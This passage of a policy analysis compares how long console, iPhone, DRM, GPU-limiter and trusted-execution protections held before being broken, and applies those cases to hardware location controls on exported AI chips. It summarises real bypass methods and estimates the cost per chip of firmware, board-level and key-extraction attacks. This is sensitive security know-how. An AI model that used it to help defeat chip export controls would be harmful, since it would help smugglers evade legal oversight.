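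The Xbox One's security has failed only on the original 2013 model. Microsoft had designed circuits to detect sudden drops in voltage but did not switch them on until the end of 2014, according to The CyberSec Guru. Later models also split the security work between two processors. KitGuru reported in March 2026 that the break did not affect the Xbox One S, the Xbox One X or the Xbox Series consoles. Gaasedelen suspected that a well-timed fault could make a chip ignore the voltage detectors too, but had no plans to try it.

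Schneier (2026), in *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked*, called the break "an impressive feat". The break supports his earlier remark about hack-proof systems, but it also fits Chen's view that a console can be secure enough for its purpose. Commenters in crtasm's thread pointed out that Microsoft had stopped making the Xbox One in 2020.

### Did anyone try?

The Xbox One may have held less because of its design than because people had little reason to hack it. Since 2016, Microsoft's developer mode has let owners install their own apps, including emulators that play games from older consoles. Kotaku reports that the YouTuber Modern Vintage Gamer argues this probably removed much of the motivation to hack the console. Pirates had little reason to bother either, because most of its games also ran on PCs, where they are easier to copy. The PlayStation 4 was also a more attractive target because it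 outsold the Xbox One by two to one.

The date of a break can't settle this by itself. Suppose that skilled people begin serious attempts at a rate of *a* per year, and that each attempt takes *d* years and succeeds with probability *q*. The average time from launch to break is then roughly

1/(*a* × *q*) + *d* years.

Suppose *d* is two years, about as long as Gaasedelen needed. The average time to a break is then twelve years whether one person tries every ten years and always succeeds, or one person tries every year and only one attempt in ten succeeds. The record would look the same for both consoles, even though the first is neglected and the second is hard to break.

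To tell whether a device held because it was secure or because few people attacked it, we need to know how many attacks failed, and hackers rarely publish their failures. *Xbox One Security Streak Broken After Console Reportedly Hacked* (Windows Report) quotes Gaasedelen as saying that "some kind of iron curtain came down" on Xbox security in 2013. This suggests that people tried and failed, but it doesn't tell us how many tried or for how long. A manufacturer could get better evidence by paying several outside teams to attack a chip and recording the hours each one spent, including the teams that gave up.

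Without such a count, the next best evidence comes from cases where the incentive to attack changed but the design didn't, or the reverse. The Xbox One's first years are one such case. Until 2016, the console had no developer mode, and Microsoft had not begun its programme of selling its own new games for both Xbox and PC. People who wanted to run their own software or play exclusives such as *Halo 5* without paying therefore had good reason to attack it. Eight of the eleven consoles in the earlier table were first broken within 25 months of launch. The Xbox One lasted longer than that before developer mode arrived, so developer mode can't be the whole explanation.

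The PlayStation 4 had no such mode and more owners, yet its hardware root of trust still has no widely documented break. Strong demand was evidently not enough to produce one. The comparison is imperfect because people who could already hack the console through its software had less need to attack the hardware.

Gaasedelen's own work is the best evidence for the low-interest explanation. He broke the boot ROM alone in about two years, with no experience of this kind of attack, which suggests that breaking the original model required closer to two years of skilled work than twelve. An attacker in 2014 would have found it harder, because Gaasedelen could study Chen's 2019 talk, which laid out much of the design, and use AI tools that did not exist when the console came out.

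Good design probably explains why the Xbox One wasn't broken in its early years and why nobody found an easy software route to full control. Attackers' lack of interest probably explains much of the rest of its record. Someone planning a chip control should therefore not count on a similar design lasting twelve years, particularly if well-funded attackers start on the first day.

Reducing the incentive to hack a console also helps protect it, and Microsoft is still doing this. In October 2026 it announced Xbox Labs, a division that *In the Age of Jailbroken Consoles* (Barr, 2026) describes as an explicit embrace of AI-assisted modding. This approach is hard to apply to export controls. Microsoft could give hobbyists what they wanted while still protecting its games, but smugglers want the very computing power that the controls are meant to deny them.

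### From one-tap jailbreaks to boot ROM breaks

iPhones are a better test in this respect, because plenty of people have always wanted to break them. In the early 2010s many owners jailbroke their phones to install apps and features that Apple didn't allow. In 2011 they could do it by visiting a website called JailbreakMe. When a tool called evasi0n came out in February 2013, Jay Freeman, who ran the main store for jailbreak software, counted nearly seven million jailbroken devices in four days.

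Public jailbreaks later became less frequent, and most of the newer ones stopped working whenever the phone restarted. Apple had made its software harder to attack, but it had also removed some popular reasons to jailbreak by adding quick settings in 2013 and allowing third-party keyboards in 2014. Hackers also had a new reason to keep their methods secret, because in 2015 Zerodium, a company that bought and resold software flaws, offered $1 million for a way to jailbreak an iPhone remotely. The decline in public jailbreaks is therefore weak evidence of how many private ones existed. The offer does show that someone badly wanted to break the iPhone's security, and there is no comparable evidence for the Xbox One.

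Boot ROM breaks have been much rarer than ordinary jailbreaks. In 2010, George Hotz published one that worked on the iPhone 4. The next, checkm8, came from a researcher known as axi0mX in September 2019. Trail of Bits' *Tethered jailbreaks are back* (2019) lists the affected phones as the iPhone 4S (released in 2011) through the iPhone X (2017). The iPhone 4S had therefore gone almost eight years without a public break of its boot ROM, and the iPhone X less than two. Apple had carried the same flaw through seven generations of chips. Reusing boot code saves work and keeps well-tested code in service, but it means one discovery can compromise many years of products.

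Apple's next two generations, the A12 (2018) and A13 (2019), did not have that flaw. They held until 18 June 2026, when the company Paradigm Shift published the usbliter8 exploit after coordinating with Apple. That was seven years and nine months after the first A12 iPhone went on sale, and six years and nine months after the first A13 iPhone. The Hacker News' *Unpatchable 'usbliter8' Exploit Breaks Apple A12 and A13 SecureROM Boot Chain* reports that the attack takes less than two seconds, but that the attacker must have the phone in hand and connect it to a special circuit board. The public exploit does not cover the A14 (2020) or anything later.

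Paradigm Shift sells exploits to defence and law-enforcement customers, so someone may have used the flaw before the company published it.

| Break | Devices covered | What it gives the attacker | What it does not give |
|---|---|---|---|
| checkm8, September 2019 | iPhone 4S to iPhone X | Control of the phone's start-up, over a cable | Remote access, lasting control after a restart, or data behind a strong passcode |
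| Bliss, March 2026 | Original 2013 Xbox One | Control of all software, and decrypted firmware and games | Later Xbox models, or an attack without soldering |
| usbliter8, June 2026 | iPhones with A12 or A13 chips, and some Apple Watches | Control of the phone's start-up, using a special circuit board | Remote access, or lasting control after a restart |

In all three cases the flaw is permanent, but the attacker has to repeat the attack each time the device starts. This seriously limits an iPhone thief or a spy, because the owner can restart the phone. It matters much less when the attacker is the owner, as with a smuggled chip, because the owner can leave the attacking circuit connected to repeat the attack automatically.

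Forensic laboratories value boot ROM breaks because the breaks let them load their own software before the phone's normal system starts. Elcomsoft's *A12 usbliter8 BootROM sigpatches* (2026), from a company that sells phone-extraction tools, describes using them to decrypt and copy data. But when checkm8 came out, Trail of Bits advised owners that a strong passcode with letters and numbers would still protect their data. Since 2013, iPhones have kept the keys to that data in the Secure Enclave, a separate processor with its own boot ROM, so breaking the main processor's boot ROM does not reveal them. The Enclave also limits how fast anyone can guess the passcode.

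The same separation could protect an AI chip's attestation key. One boot ROM flaw may expose a key stored in the processor that starts the chip, but an attacker may need a second break to extract a key stored in a separate processor that only signs messages. A second break is possible. Bliss was an attack on the Xbox One's security processor itself, and in 2020 the Chinese hacking group Pangu reported an unpatchable flaw in the Secure Enclave of some older iPhones.

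## How much is a delay worth?

PC games are one of the few products for which someone has estimated how much money a delay is worth. Many publishers protect new releases with Denuvo, which disguises parts of a game's code, ties each copy to the buyer's computer and contacts a server from time to time. In *Revenue effects of Denuvo digital rights management on PC video games* (Entertainment Computing), the economist William Volckmann estimated how much publishers lose when hackers crack Denuvo early rather than late.

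Volckmann studied 86 Denuvo games released on the online shop Steam between September 2014 and the end of 2022, a sample described in heise online's *Games*. A simple comparison of cracked and uncracked games could have misled him, because if crackers went for the biggest hits first, the two groups would differ in popularity as well as in protection. So he looked for traits that predicted a quick crack. Price, popularity and genre did not, TechSpot reports, and he therefore treated the date of each crack as random. If crackers open one game in its second week and a similar one in its sixth month, the difference in revenue is then a fair estimate of what early piracy cost the first game.

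A crack in the first two weeks cost about 20% of a game's total revenue, according to Mein-MMO's *„20 Percent“*. The loss shrank each week the protection held, and a crack after week 12 cost almost nothing. On average, Denuvo protected 15% of revenue (the median was 20%). In the abstract quoted in TweakTown's *Piracy can reduce sales revenues by 20%*, Volckmann found "little justification" for keeping Denuvo longer than three months, especially as players dislike it and it can cause technical problems. Several large publishers already remove it a few months after release.

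Mein-MMO also reports that crackers broke the protection on a quarter of the games within about seven weeks, half within five months and three quarters within a little over a year. So between half and three quarters of the games were still protected at week 12, when their publishers had already received nearly all the benefit. Most of those games count as failures if the only test is whether someone eventually cracked them, but their publishers had little reason to care by then.

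The study has some weak points. Steam doesn't publish weekly sales, so the revenue figures are estimates. The lottery assumption holds only for the traits that Volckmann could measure, and something else, such as advance publicity, might attract both early buyers and crackers. He also compared Denuvo games only with each other, which leaves out any customers who refused to buy a game because it had Denuvo. Even so, a crack in month six probably costs the publisher less than one on the first day, because games sell fastest, and at the highest price, when they are new.

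### Denuvo's record

The delay Denuvo provides has varied widely. According to Tom's Hardware's *A brief history of Denuvo DRM and the new hypervisor bypass*, crackers took about a month to beat the first version in 2014, which was unusually long for a PC game. An upgraded version held for about a year and a half, until a burst of cracks in 2017 made release-day piracy normal again. Another layer of disguise, added around 2018, meant crackers again needed weeks or months for each game, but they caught up by 2019. Between 2020 and 2025, only two crackers, Empress and later voices38, seem to have worked on current versions, and most games stayed uncracked.

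Then, in December 2025, a collective called MKDev published a demonstration of a general method for getting around Denuvo. It uses a hypervisor, a layer of software that runs underneath the operating system. Denuvo runs inside Windows as an ordinary program, so when it checks which computer it is on, the hypervisor can intercept the check and return the result that a legitimate copy would get. Crackers call this a bypass rather than a crack because Denuvo stays in the game, but people can still play without paying.

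Other groups soon adapted the method to new releases. *Resident Evil Requiem* was bypassed within an hour of release, and by the time *Pragmata* was due out, DSOGaming reported that bypasses had begun appearing before release day. In late April, *Denuvo cracked* (Fontana, 2026) relayed reports that hackers could get past Denuvo in practically every single-player game. HotHardware reported the same, except for virtual-reality games.

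To use the bypass, players have to turn off several of Windows' security features and give a stranger's software complete control of their computer. Early versions also required them to disable Secure Boot, which checks the software that starts a PC. Some popular distributors of pirated games refused to carry the bypasses until that requirement went away. Some players still prefer to wait for a conventional crack.

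Denuvo has also gone to court. On 14 September 2026 it sued voices38, a cracker it had not identified, in California over cracks for at least 26 games, according to VGC's *Denuvo sues game hacker for releasing ‘cracks’ for 26 games* (2026). The suit led another group, DenuvOwO, which had released bypasses for more than 60 games, to disband within two weeks. Others may be able to take over its work, because a forum user quoted in *DenuvOwO Cracks gehören nun offenkundig der Geschichte an* (Sobiraj, 2026) suspects that every release contains the source code. Enquiries to Discord, Reddit and Steam's owner failed to identify voices38, according to a later article, *Denuvo versus voices38* (Sobiraj, 2026). Denuvo asked the court for more time, until 15 March, and voices38 kept releasing cracks.

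If Volckmann's estimates still apply, a delay of a few hours exposes a publisher to roughly the full 20% loss. The actual loss may be smaller, because his sample ends before the bypass appeared and the bypass requires users to take risks with their computers that an ordinary crack doesn't. But Denuvo no longer provides the months of delay that made it worth buying.

The way Denuvo's delay collapsed matters for AI chips. For more than eleven years, Denuvo's makers restored the delay each time they lost it. Then a single technique removed it for nearly the whole catalogue in about five months. In November 2025, the average of Denuvo's past delays would have been a very bad forecast for 2026. The technique is also relevant to chip controls that run as a program on the owner's server. They have the same weakness, because the owner controls everything underneath the program. It is harder to use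 a hypervisor to fake an answer that the chip itself signs, because the signing key sits below any layer the owner can install.

### A simple model of delay

Volckmann's result suggests a model that works for other products. Suppose the value of whatever a protection guards halves every *h* years. Suppose also that the protection works perfectly for *T* years and then fails completely. By that time the value has halved *T*/*h* times. With steady halving, the total value still to come shrinks at the same rate, so the share of the value that the delay protects is

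1 − 2<sup>−*T*/*h*</sup>.

The half-lives in this table are illustrative, chosen to show how the formula behaves.

| Product | Half-life of its value | Delay | Share protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game | 2 weeks | 1 week | 29% |
| Game | 2 weeks | 12 weeks | 98% |
| AI chip | 2 years | 3 years | 65% |
| AI chip | 2 years | 12 years | 98% |

A twelve-week delay protects the game as much as a twelve-year delay would protect the chip. The Xbox One's boot ROM held for about twelve years. The model's figures for the game also fit Volckmann's findings fairly well. If piracy from the first day costs 20% of revenue, then in the model a crack after four weeks costs 5%, and one after twelve weeks costs 0.3%.

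The formula overstates how much a delay protects chips, though. A later crack can't undo the sale of a game, but a smuggler can buy a locked chip today and unlock it when a break arrives. By then, a chip bought two years after launch has had two years less protection than one bought on the first day. If buyers receive the chips at an even rate over the first two years, and we count only the value of chips already in their hands, a three-year delay with a two-year half-life protects about 51% of the value instead of 65%.

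### How fast do AI chips lose their value?

Evidence on the half-life of AI chips is messy, partly because many of the people who talk about it sell or rent out chips. In March 2025 Jensen Huang was promoting Nvidia's new Blackwell chips when he said that once they were shipping in volume, "you couldn't give Hoppers away". (Hopper is the previous generation, which includes the H100.) That November, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors that A100 chips, which are a generation older than Hopper, were running at full utilization. She was answering worries that customers' old chips would soon be worthless.

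Rental prices can support either view. In *$2 H100s*, Eugene Cheah (2024) described a fall from about $8 an hour in 2023 to under $2 by October 2024. Two halvings in little more than a year would mean a half-life of well under a year, but the 2023 price reflected a severe shortage, so the fall is weak evidence of how fast the chips lose value as they age. A year later Michael Intrator, chief executive of the cloud company CoreWeave, told CNBC that after a contract for a batch of H100s ended, the company rented them to a new customer at 95% of the original price. CoreWeave borrows heavily to buy GPUs, so it has an incentive to say that they hold their value.

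A less partial estimate comes from the rate at which new chips improve. In 2024 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, put the gain in performance per dollar at about 30% a year. For an old chip to remain equally good value, its price has to fall by the same factor each year, which gives a half-life of

ln 2 / ln 1.3 ≈ 2.6 years.

This ignores electricity costs, which make old chips less attractive, and shortages, which make them more attractive. With a half-life of 2.6 years, a three-year delay protects 55% of the value and a twelve-year delay protects 96%. A delay of 18 months, the length of the minimum ban in the AI Overwatch Act, protects about a third. If the half-life were four years, these figures would fall to 41%, 88% and 23% respectively.

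A chip that has lost most of its price can still do a lot of computing, however. In 2025 Alphabet depreciated its servers over six years and Meta over five and a half. Amazon shortened the period for some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development. That November the investor Michael Burry accused the big cloud companies of overstating their profits by assuming such long lives, since new chips come out every two or three years. But his argument is about when a chip stops being competitive, and an owner who can't buy the new one may keep the old one running.

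### Do short lifetimes limit the damage?

Advocates of chip controls have used these short product cycles to support their case. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, a paper that came out of an August 2024 workshop of hardware-security, machine-learning and policy researchers, that "planned obsolescence" limits the impact of attacks. If a chip is in use for only a few years, attackers have little time to find a break or profit from it. They assume that AI chips last around three years, or that a new generation replaces them every two. They also assume that each generation fixes the known flaws of the last, so attackers have to start again.

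The argument depends heavily on the three-year figure. Suppose every chip is useless after *L* years. The share of value that a delay protects is then

(1 − 2<sup>−*T*/*h*</sup>) / (1 − 2<sup>−*L*/*h*</sup>).

If *L* is three years, a three-year delay protects all of a chip's value, because the chip is no longer useful by the time the protection is broken. If *L* is six years and the half-life is 2.6 years, the same delay protects 69% of the value, but the attacker still gets three years of use out of every chip.

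Six years is the more plausible figure. For their assumption, O'Gara and colleagues cite a study of GPU failures in Titan, an American supercomputer that ran for almost seven years, and Meta's report on training its Llama 3 model, which used 16,384 H100s. Over 54 days, Meta recorded 148 interruptions from faulty GPUs and 72 from faulty GPU memory. At that rate, the number of faults in a year would equal about 9% of the number of chips. Even if every fault permanently disabled a chip, three quarters of the chips would still work after three years and more than half after six.

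An owner can also make up for old chips by using more of them. Six years of progress at 30% a year multiplies performance per dollar by 4.8, so someone with six-year-old chips needs hardware that originally cost about five times as much to do the same work. That hardware would use more electricity and floor space, and the largest training runs work less well when spread over many slower chips. A cloud company in Texas would probably replace the old chips. A company in China that can't legally buy the replacement would compare them with whatever else it can get, and might find them well worth running. To that buyer, the value of a chip could halve much more slowly than its market price elsewhere, so more of that value would be left when the protection failed.

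Chips' long lives also cause a problem when a control is introduced, because chips already sold without it will keep working. O'Gara and colleagues warn that the longer controls take to develop, the more of these chips there will be. They therefore favour methods that manufacturers can add to existing chips. A firmware update could add location reporting to some chips already in data centres, whereas a new security processor would help only with future chips.

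### Do attackers have to start again?

The other assumption is partly right. The 2026 breaks of the Xbox One and the iPhone did not work on later models. But an earlier flaw in Apple's boot ROM was present in seven generations of chips, so a new model may still use old security code.

Even when a new chip fixes the old vulnerability, the people who found it keep their equipment, software tools and knowledge of how the designers think. Suppose the first generation takes three years to break, and each of the next two takes half as long as the one before. With a half-life of 2.6 years, the protected share falls from 55% to 33% and then to 18%. The halving is only an illustration. Denuvo shows that a redesign can sometimes win back all the lost time, but also that it may do nothing against an attack on a lower layer of the system.

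Physical attacks are getting cheaper as well. O'Gara and colleagues point to falling prices for electron microscopes, which can image a chip's circuits, and for focused ion beams, which can alter them. Machine learning has improved techniques for extracting secrets from signals such as a chip's power use. But circuits keep shrinking and chips have more layers of wiring, which makes it harder to find the few circuits that matter. O'Gara and colleagues don't assess which trend is stronger. They suggest varying chip designs, which would make attackers' accumulated skill less useful because those who had mastered one design would know less about the next, but each extra design costs money to build and test.

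AI could shorten the delay further. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to its model Claude Mythos Preview, citing a leap in hacking ability. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, June 2026) reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend. It was less clear that the model had brought a practical gain in finding flaws. Someone attacking a chip control has to find a flaw before exploiting it, and finding it may take longer.

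A single jump of that size would not ruin a good control. If it brought every break forward by seven months, a three-year delay would become one of two years and five months, and the protected share would fall from 55% to about 47%. Continued acceleration would be much more serious. Suppose that a break requires *W* years of work at the pace attackers can manage on launch day, and that their pace then doubles every year. They finish after

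*T* = log<sub>2</sub>(1 + *W* × ln 2) years.

A break that would take twelve years at the original pace takes 3.2 years, and one that would take three years takes 1.6. Very strong protection therefore loses most of its advantage, because attackers quickly finish much of the work that was supposed to occupy them in the later years.

Doubling every year is a guess, and probably too fast for attacks on hardware. AI helped Gaasedelen rehearse his Xbox attack in software, but he still had to restart real consoles millions of times. AI can't make a console start faster or a laboratory's only ion beam available sooner. Attacks on firmware have fewer such limits, since an attacker with a copy of the code can run as many searches as their computing power allows.

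Besides finding bugs, AI could help designers with formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a component behaves as specified. O'Gara and colleagues recommend it for the most critical components, and better AI should make such proofs easier to produce. But permanent code can benefit only from the proofs available before the chip ships, while attackers can try again years later with better tools.

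### A break that nobody announces

Secrecy can make a delay impossible to measure, though it doesn't shorten it. Volckmann could date the cracks in his sample because crackers publish them. A government that had broken a chip control would gain by keeping quiet. Nvidia can't repair a flaw it doesn't know about, and American officials would keep approving exports because they believed the control still worked. Governments can keep such secrets for decades. Britain read messages from Germany's Enigma cipher machines during much of the Second World War, and the public learned of it only in the 1970s.

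The time without a known break is therefore only an upper limit on how long a control has held. Suppose a state breaks a control after three years and nobody finds out for another four. If the chips' value halves every 2.6 years, the control protected 55% of that value. An analyst who assumed the break happened when it was discovered would put the figure at 85%, and might well recommend the same design for the next generation of chips.

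## What does a break cost for each device?

A single break is enough to ruin the copy protection on a film, because everyone else can then copy the unprotected version. *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution* (Biddle, England and colleagues, 2002) makes this argument, which four Microsoft engineers presented at a workshop on DRM. It uses "darknet" to mean all the ways people share copies, from file-sharing networks to discs that students pass round a dormitory. The paper assumes that some users will always get any widely sold work in a form they can copy, if only because a few of them are experts; that users will copy a work if they can and if it interests them; and that fast connections link users to one another. If all three assumptions hold, stronger copy protection doesn't help much, because someone will still get a copy they can share.

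The argument is as much about sharing copies as about breaking DRM. Biddle and colleagues thought that even a DRM scheme with a universal break would be "highly effective" if people could share only within small, isolated groups. They also noted that physical goods had never had this problem to the same degree, because small-scale copying usually cost too much to be worthwhile and the police and courts could stop large-scale copying.

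A GPU is a physical good, so the attacker has to open each one separately. The owner can rent a GPU out over the internet, but two customers who share it equally each get half the computing power. But a company that trains an AI model on 10,000 smuggled chips can copy the finished model as often as it likes, although every copy still needs chips to run on.

### When one break opens every chip

The method of breaking a chip can still spread like a pirated film, because it is often software. Biddle and colleagues called this weakness "break once, break everywhere", and their main example was the DVD copy-protection scheme. DeCSS, the code that defeated it, spread through websites, newsgroups and even T-shirts. After a class break like this, a smuggler still has to buy and ship each GPU, but can then unlock it with just a download.

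Class breaks usually exploit something that all the devices share, such as a firmware flaw or a common secret key. Anderson's *Tamper Resistance*, another chapter of the security-engineering textbook, compares pay-TV cards with bank cards. Subscribers' pay-TV cards often shared the same secret key, so pirates who extracted it from one card could make any number of counterfeits. A thief who breaks into the chip on a bank card can steal only from that account. Anderson also mentions that reverse engineering of remote car keys led to class breaks that noticeably increased car theft, so class breaks can also affect goods that nobody can copy.

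The manufacturer gives each AI chip its own attestation keys, much as each bank card has its own keys. But every chip of a model normally runs the same firmware, so the firmware is more like the shared pay-TV key.

### Opening 10,000 chips

In symbols, the cost per device is

*F*/*n* + *m*,

where *F* is the one-time cost, *n* the number of chips the attacker opens and *m* the cost of opening each one. As *n* grows, *F*/*n* shrinks towards zero, but *m* stays where it is. The amounts in this table are illustrative.

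| Attack | *F* | *m* | Cost per chip for 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware flaw | $2 million | Near $0 | $200 |
| Board-level attack | $50 million | $2,000 | $7,000 |
| Key extraction from each chip | $50 million | $40,000 | $45,000 |

Finding a firmware flaw takes skilled researchers, but nobody has to touch the individual chips afterwards. In a board-level attack, a technician alters the circuit board around each chip, as owners must do to use Bliss on the Xbox One. Extracting a private key from the silicon takes laboratory equipment and may ruin the chip.

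Whether these costs would deter a smuggler depends on the price of the chips. Ferreira (2026), in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*, reported on 26 November that Chinese sellers were asking up to $3.4 million for a server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips, five to six times the American price. Including the rest of the server, that is up to $425,000 a chip, against roughly $71,000 to $85,000 in the United States. At the highest asking price, the gap is at least $340,000 a chip.

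Opening the chip through the firmware flaw would cost less than 0.1% of that gap, the board-level attack 2% and key extraction 13%. Even the most expensive attack would leave the smuggler with most of the markup. If buyers with a fixed budget had to pay the whole $45,000 themselves, they would get about a tenth fewer chips, which would slow them down a little but not stop them.

The B300 price reflects scarcity, though, and the attacks are less attractive when chips are cheaper. If the Chinese price fell to one and a half times the American one, the gap would be around $40,000, and key extraction would lose money. The attacks are also less attractive for old chips. *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (James, 2026) reported in June that servers with five-year-old A100 chips had tripled in price in China, to as much as $82,000, or about $10,000 a chip for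 an eight-chip server. At that price, a smuggler might just be able to afford the board-level attack, but not key extraction.

Scale matters as well. For 100 chips, the board-level attack costs

$50,000,000/100 + $2,000 = $502,000

a chip, which is more than the chip sells for in China. The attacker needs roughly 150 chips, or 19 servers, before the $340,000 gap covers the cost.

This would protect against small smugglers if each had to find the break alone, but they could buy it from a specialist, just as console owners bought modchips. *US moves to 'close off indirect access' as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) described reports of thousands of B300s going up for resale after a new American rule. Someone who sold an unlocking service to that whole market could spread the $50 million over thousands of chips, even if no customer owned more than a hundred. A high *F* is therefore weak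 protection on its own, and a high *m* is more reliable because attackers can't reduce it by sharing the cost.

Spoiled chips also add to *m*. Suppose each attempt at key extraction costs $40,000 and works 80% of the time, and each failure destroys a chip worth $80,000. For every chip they open, the attackers make 1.25 attempts and destroy a quarter of a chip, so *m* rises to

1.25 × $40,000 + 0.25 × $80,000 = $70,000.

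### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

Nvidia has already tried to stop customers from using its GPUs for a particular purpose. In early 2021, cryptocurrency miners were buying up graphics cards meant for games. On 18 February, *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021) announced that the driver for Nvidia's new RTX 3060 card, the software a computer uses to control the card, would detect the calculations used to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum and cut their speed by about half. The card also checked that Nvidia had signed the driver. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Cops to Uncapping Crypto Performance on RTX 3060* recalls claims that several levels of security would make the limiter unhackable.

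Less than three weeks after the card went on sale on 25 February, Nvidia itself had broken the limiter. *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* (Smith, 2021) explained that the company had given developers and Windows testers a driver without the complete limiter. Nvidia said it had included code for internal development by mistake. The card accepted the driver because its signature was genuine, and the driver had no expiry date, so the copies people already had kept working after Nvidia withdrew it. Miners got a class break for free. But some of the limiter's other checks still worked, and the driver ran only on Windows, while industrial miners preferred Linux.

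Nvidia then put an updated limiter on most cards in the same range. NiceHash, a mining-software company, found a way to recover 70% of the full speed in August 2021, and on 8 May 2022 it announced that it had recovered 100% on all but two of the limited models, according to TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards* (2022). Those two had a third version of the limiter. Eleven days later, TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Unlocks 90% of LHRv3 Restriction for NVIDIA GPUs* (2022) reported that NiceHash had recovered 90% of the speed on them as well.

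The limiter was vulnerable because *m* was low. Smith put the profit from an unrestricted RTX 3060 at around $5 a day. If the limiter cost a miner half of that, free software that removed it paid off on the first day. If a technician had charged $2,000 to remove it from each card, the work would have taken more than two years to pay off, and few miners would have bothered. NiceHash did the research once, and its customers only had to install an update.

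The limiter's record is better when measured by delay. NiceHash's full unlock came more than 14 months after the first card went on sale, and only four months before Ethereum stopped using GPUs on 15 September 2022. But by then many miners had found other ways to use their cards fully. PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* (2022) notes that some mined a second currency at the same time, using the capacity the limiter left idle. Nvidia dropped the limiter in a new driver in October 2022.

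AI chips that run only signed firmware would be vulnerable to the same mistake. If the manufacturer signs a test version with the location check switched off, every chip that accepts that version will run without the check. The manufacturer can limit the damage by making test versions expire, or by signing them so that they run only on specific chips in its own laboratories.

### Forged statements for under $1,000

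Physical attacks can also be much cheaper than people expect. Many server processors have a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area that keeps a customer's data secret even from whoever runs the machine. The processor can sign an attestation that the protection is on. In autumn 2025, researchers published three physical attacks on the TEEs in Intel and AMD server processors.

The cheapest attack, Battering RAM, used a $50 device and worked only with an older type of memory. The Hacker News (2025) reported that a rogue cloud provider, or an insider with brief access to the server, could use it to undermine attestation and plant backdoors in protected workloads. WireTap also required access to the server, and less than $1,000 of second-hand electronics. According to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*, the attack extracted a key that Intel's older type of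 TEE uses for attestation.

The third attack, *TEE.fail*, worked on servers with newer memory. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built their equipment for under $1,000, although earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000. They took a key from an Intel processor that Intel's own checks rated as fully up to date, and could then sign any statement as if it came from that processor. They also passed Nvidia's attestation for protected GPU work while running that work unprotected, by presenting an attestation from an Nvidia GPU in a different computer as their own.

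An account in Schneier's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes TEE.fail as an attack that takes three minutes and requires control of the server's operating system. Getting that control would be hard for a dishonest cleaner in a data centre, but the owner of a smuggled server already has it.

The chip companies haven't promised to fix any of this. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), a security notice, repeats the company's position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope, meaning the product was never designed to withstand them. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigations. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has also indicated that it can't repair the weakness in existing processors with an update. *TEE Anchor* (2026), a proposal for limiting the damage, concludes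 that waiting for better hardware isn't realistic for now. It notes that guarded data centres are safer because an attacker has to install a device on each machine. That is a reasonable answer for a bank that rents servers from a reputable cloud company, but it doesn't help with export controls, because the data centre's operator may be the smuggler.

For a server with eight GPUs, $1,000 of equipment comes to $125 a chip before labour, far below the $2,000 in the board-level example. The fall from $170,000 to under $1,000 also suggests that any estimate of *m* could be much too high. If the $40,000 for key extraction were too high by the same factor, the real cost would be about $235. Physical attacks may also become unnecessary later. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's technology, cites a paper from the same year on extracting a root secret from one line of AMD server processors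 with software alone.

These attacks are less damaging to location verification than they appear. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how a customer checks two signed statements, one from the server's main processor and one from the GPU. Chuang and colleagues forged the processor's statement and borrowed the GPU's. A borrowed statement passes if the verifier checks only that some genuine GPU is present, but not if the verifier has a list of 10,000 exported GPUs and requires an answer signed with each one's own key. A smuggler would need all 10,000 keys to impersonate those GPUs, and none of the three attacks extracted a GPU key.

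After TEE.fail, some services that rely on TEEs began checking that the hardware was in a trusted data centre. Export enforcement can't use this remedy in the same way, because the hardware's location is what is in doubt.

### Why chips cost more to attack than boards

All three TEE attacks and Bliss took place on the circuit board, outside the processor. Harrison and colleagues, who reviewed more than fifty attacks on circuit boards, explain why attackers prefer to work there. The parts they have to reach are a hundred to a million times larger than those inside a chip, so the tools are cheaper and easier to find. A board is also easier to understand because it has only tens to thousands of components, while a chip may have more than a billion transistors, and the attacker must work out which of them matter.

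China already has workers skilled at working on boards. Gamers Nexus' *The NVIDIA AI GPU Black Market* (2025) describes independent repair shops that salvage parts from dead boards of banned GPUs and modify them by hand.

Harrison and colleagues found that careful design and implementation could have prevented most of the attacks they reviewed. If two chips encrypt and authenticate everything they send each other, someone who taps the wire between them learns nothing useful and can't change a message without detection. The attacker then has to attack the inside of a chip. In the illustrative figures, closing off the board-level attack would raise the attacker's cost per chip from $7,000 to $45,000. The Xbox One's designers also relied on it costing more to attack the inside of a chip than the board. But encryption can't protect a power supply, so designers have to deal with fault injection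 separately.

Anderson writes that people can rent a focused ion beam, which can be used to attack the inside of a chip, for about $100 an hour instead of buying one, and that the scarce resource is skilled reverse engineers. Machine time is also limited. If extracting each key took 100 hours, 10,000 chips would need a million hours, or about 114 machines running nonstop for a year. A smuggler with enough money might still be unable to find the machines or the people.

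Good hardware is of limited use if an attacker can avoid it. Anderson and his students spent much of 2000 to 2005 attacking the IBM 4758, a tamper-resistant processor that banks used to protect customers' PINs. They never found a way to attack its hardware. But most customers ran banking software on it with flaws that let a programmer extract PINs or keys by sending a series of ordinary commands. Attackers choose the cheapest route, so a manufacturer that raised the cost of key extraction to $400,000 a chip would gain nothing while attackers could break the same chip through a firmware flaw for $200.

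### Thousands of locks on one chip

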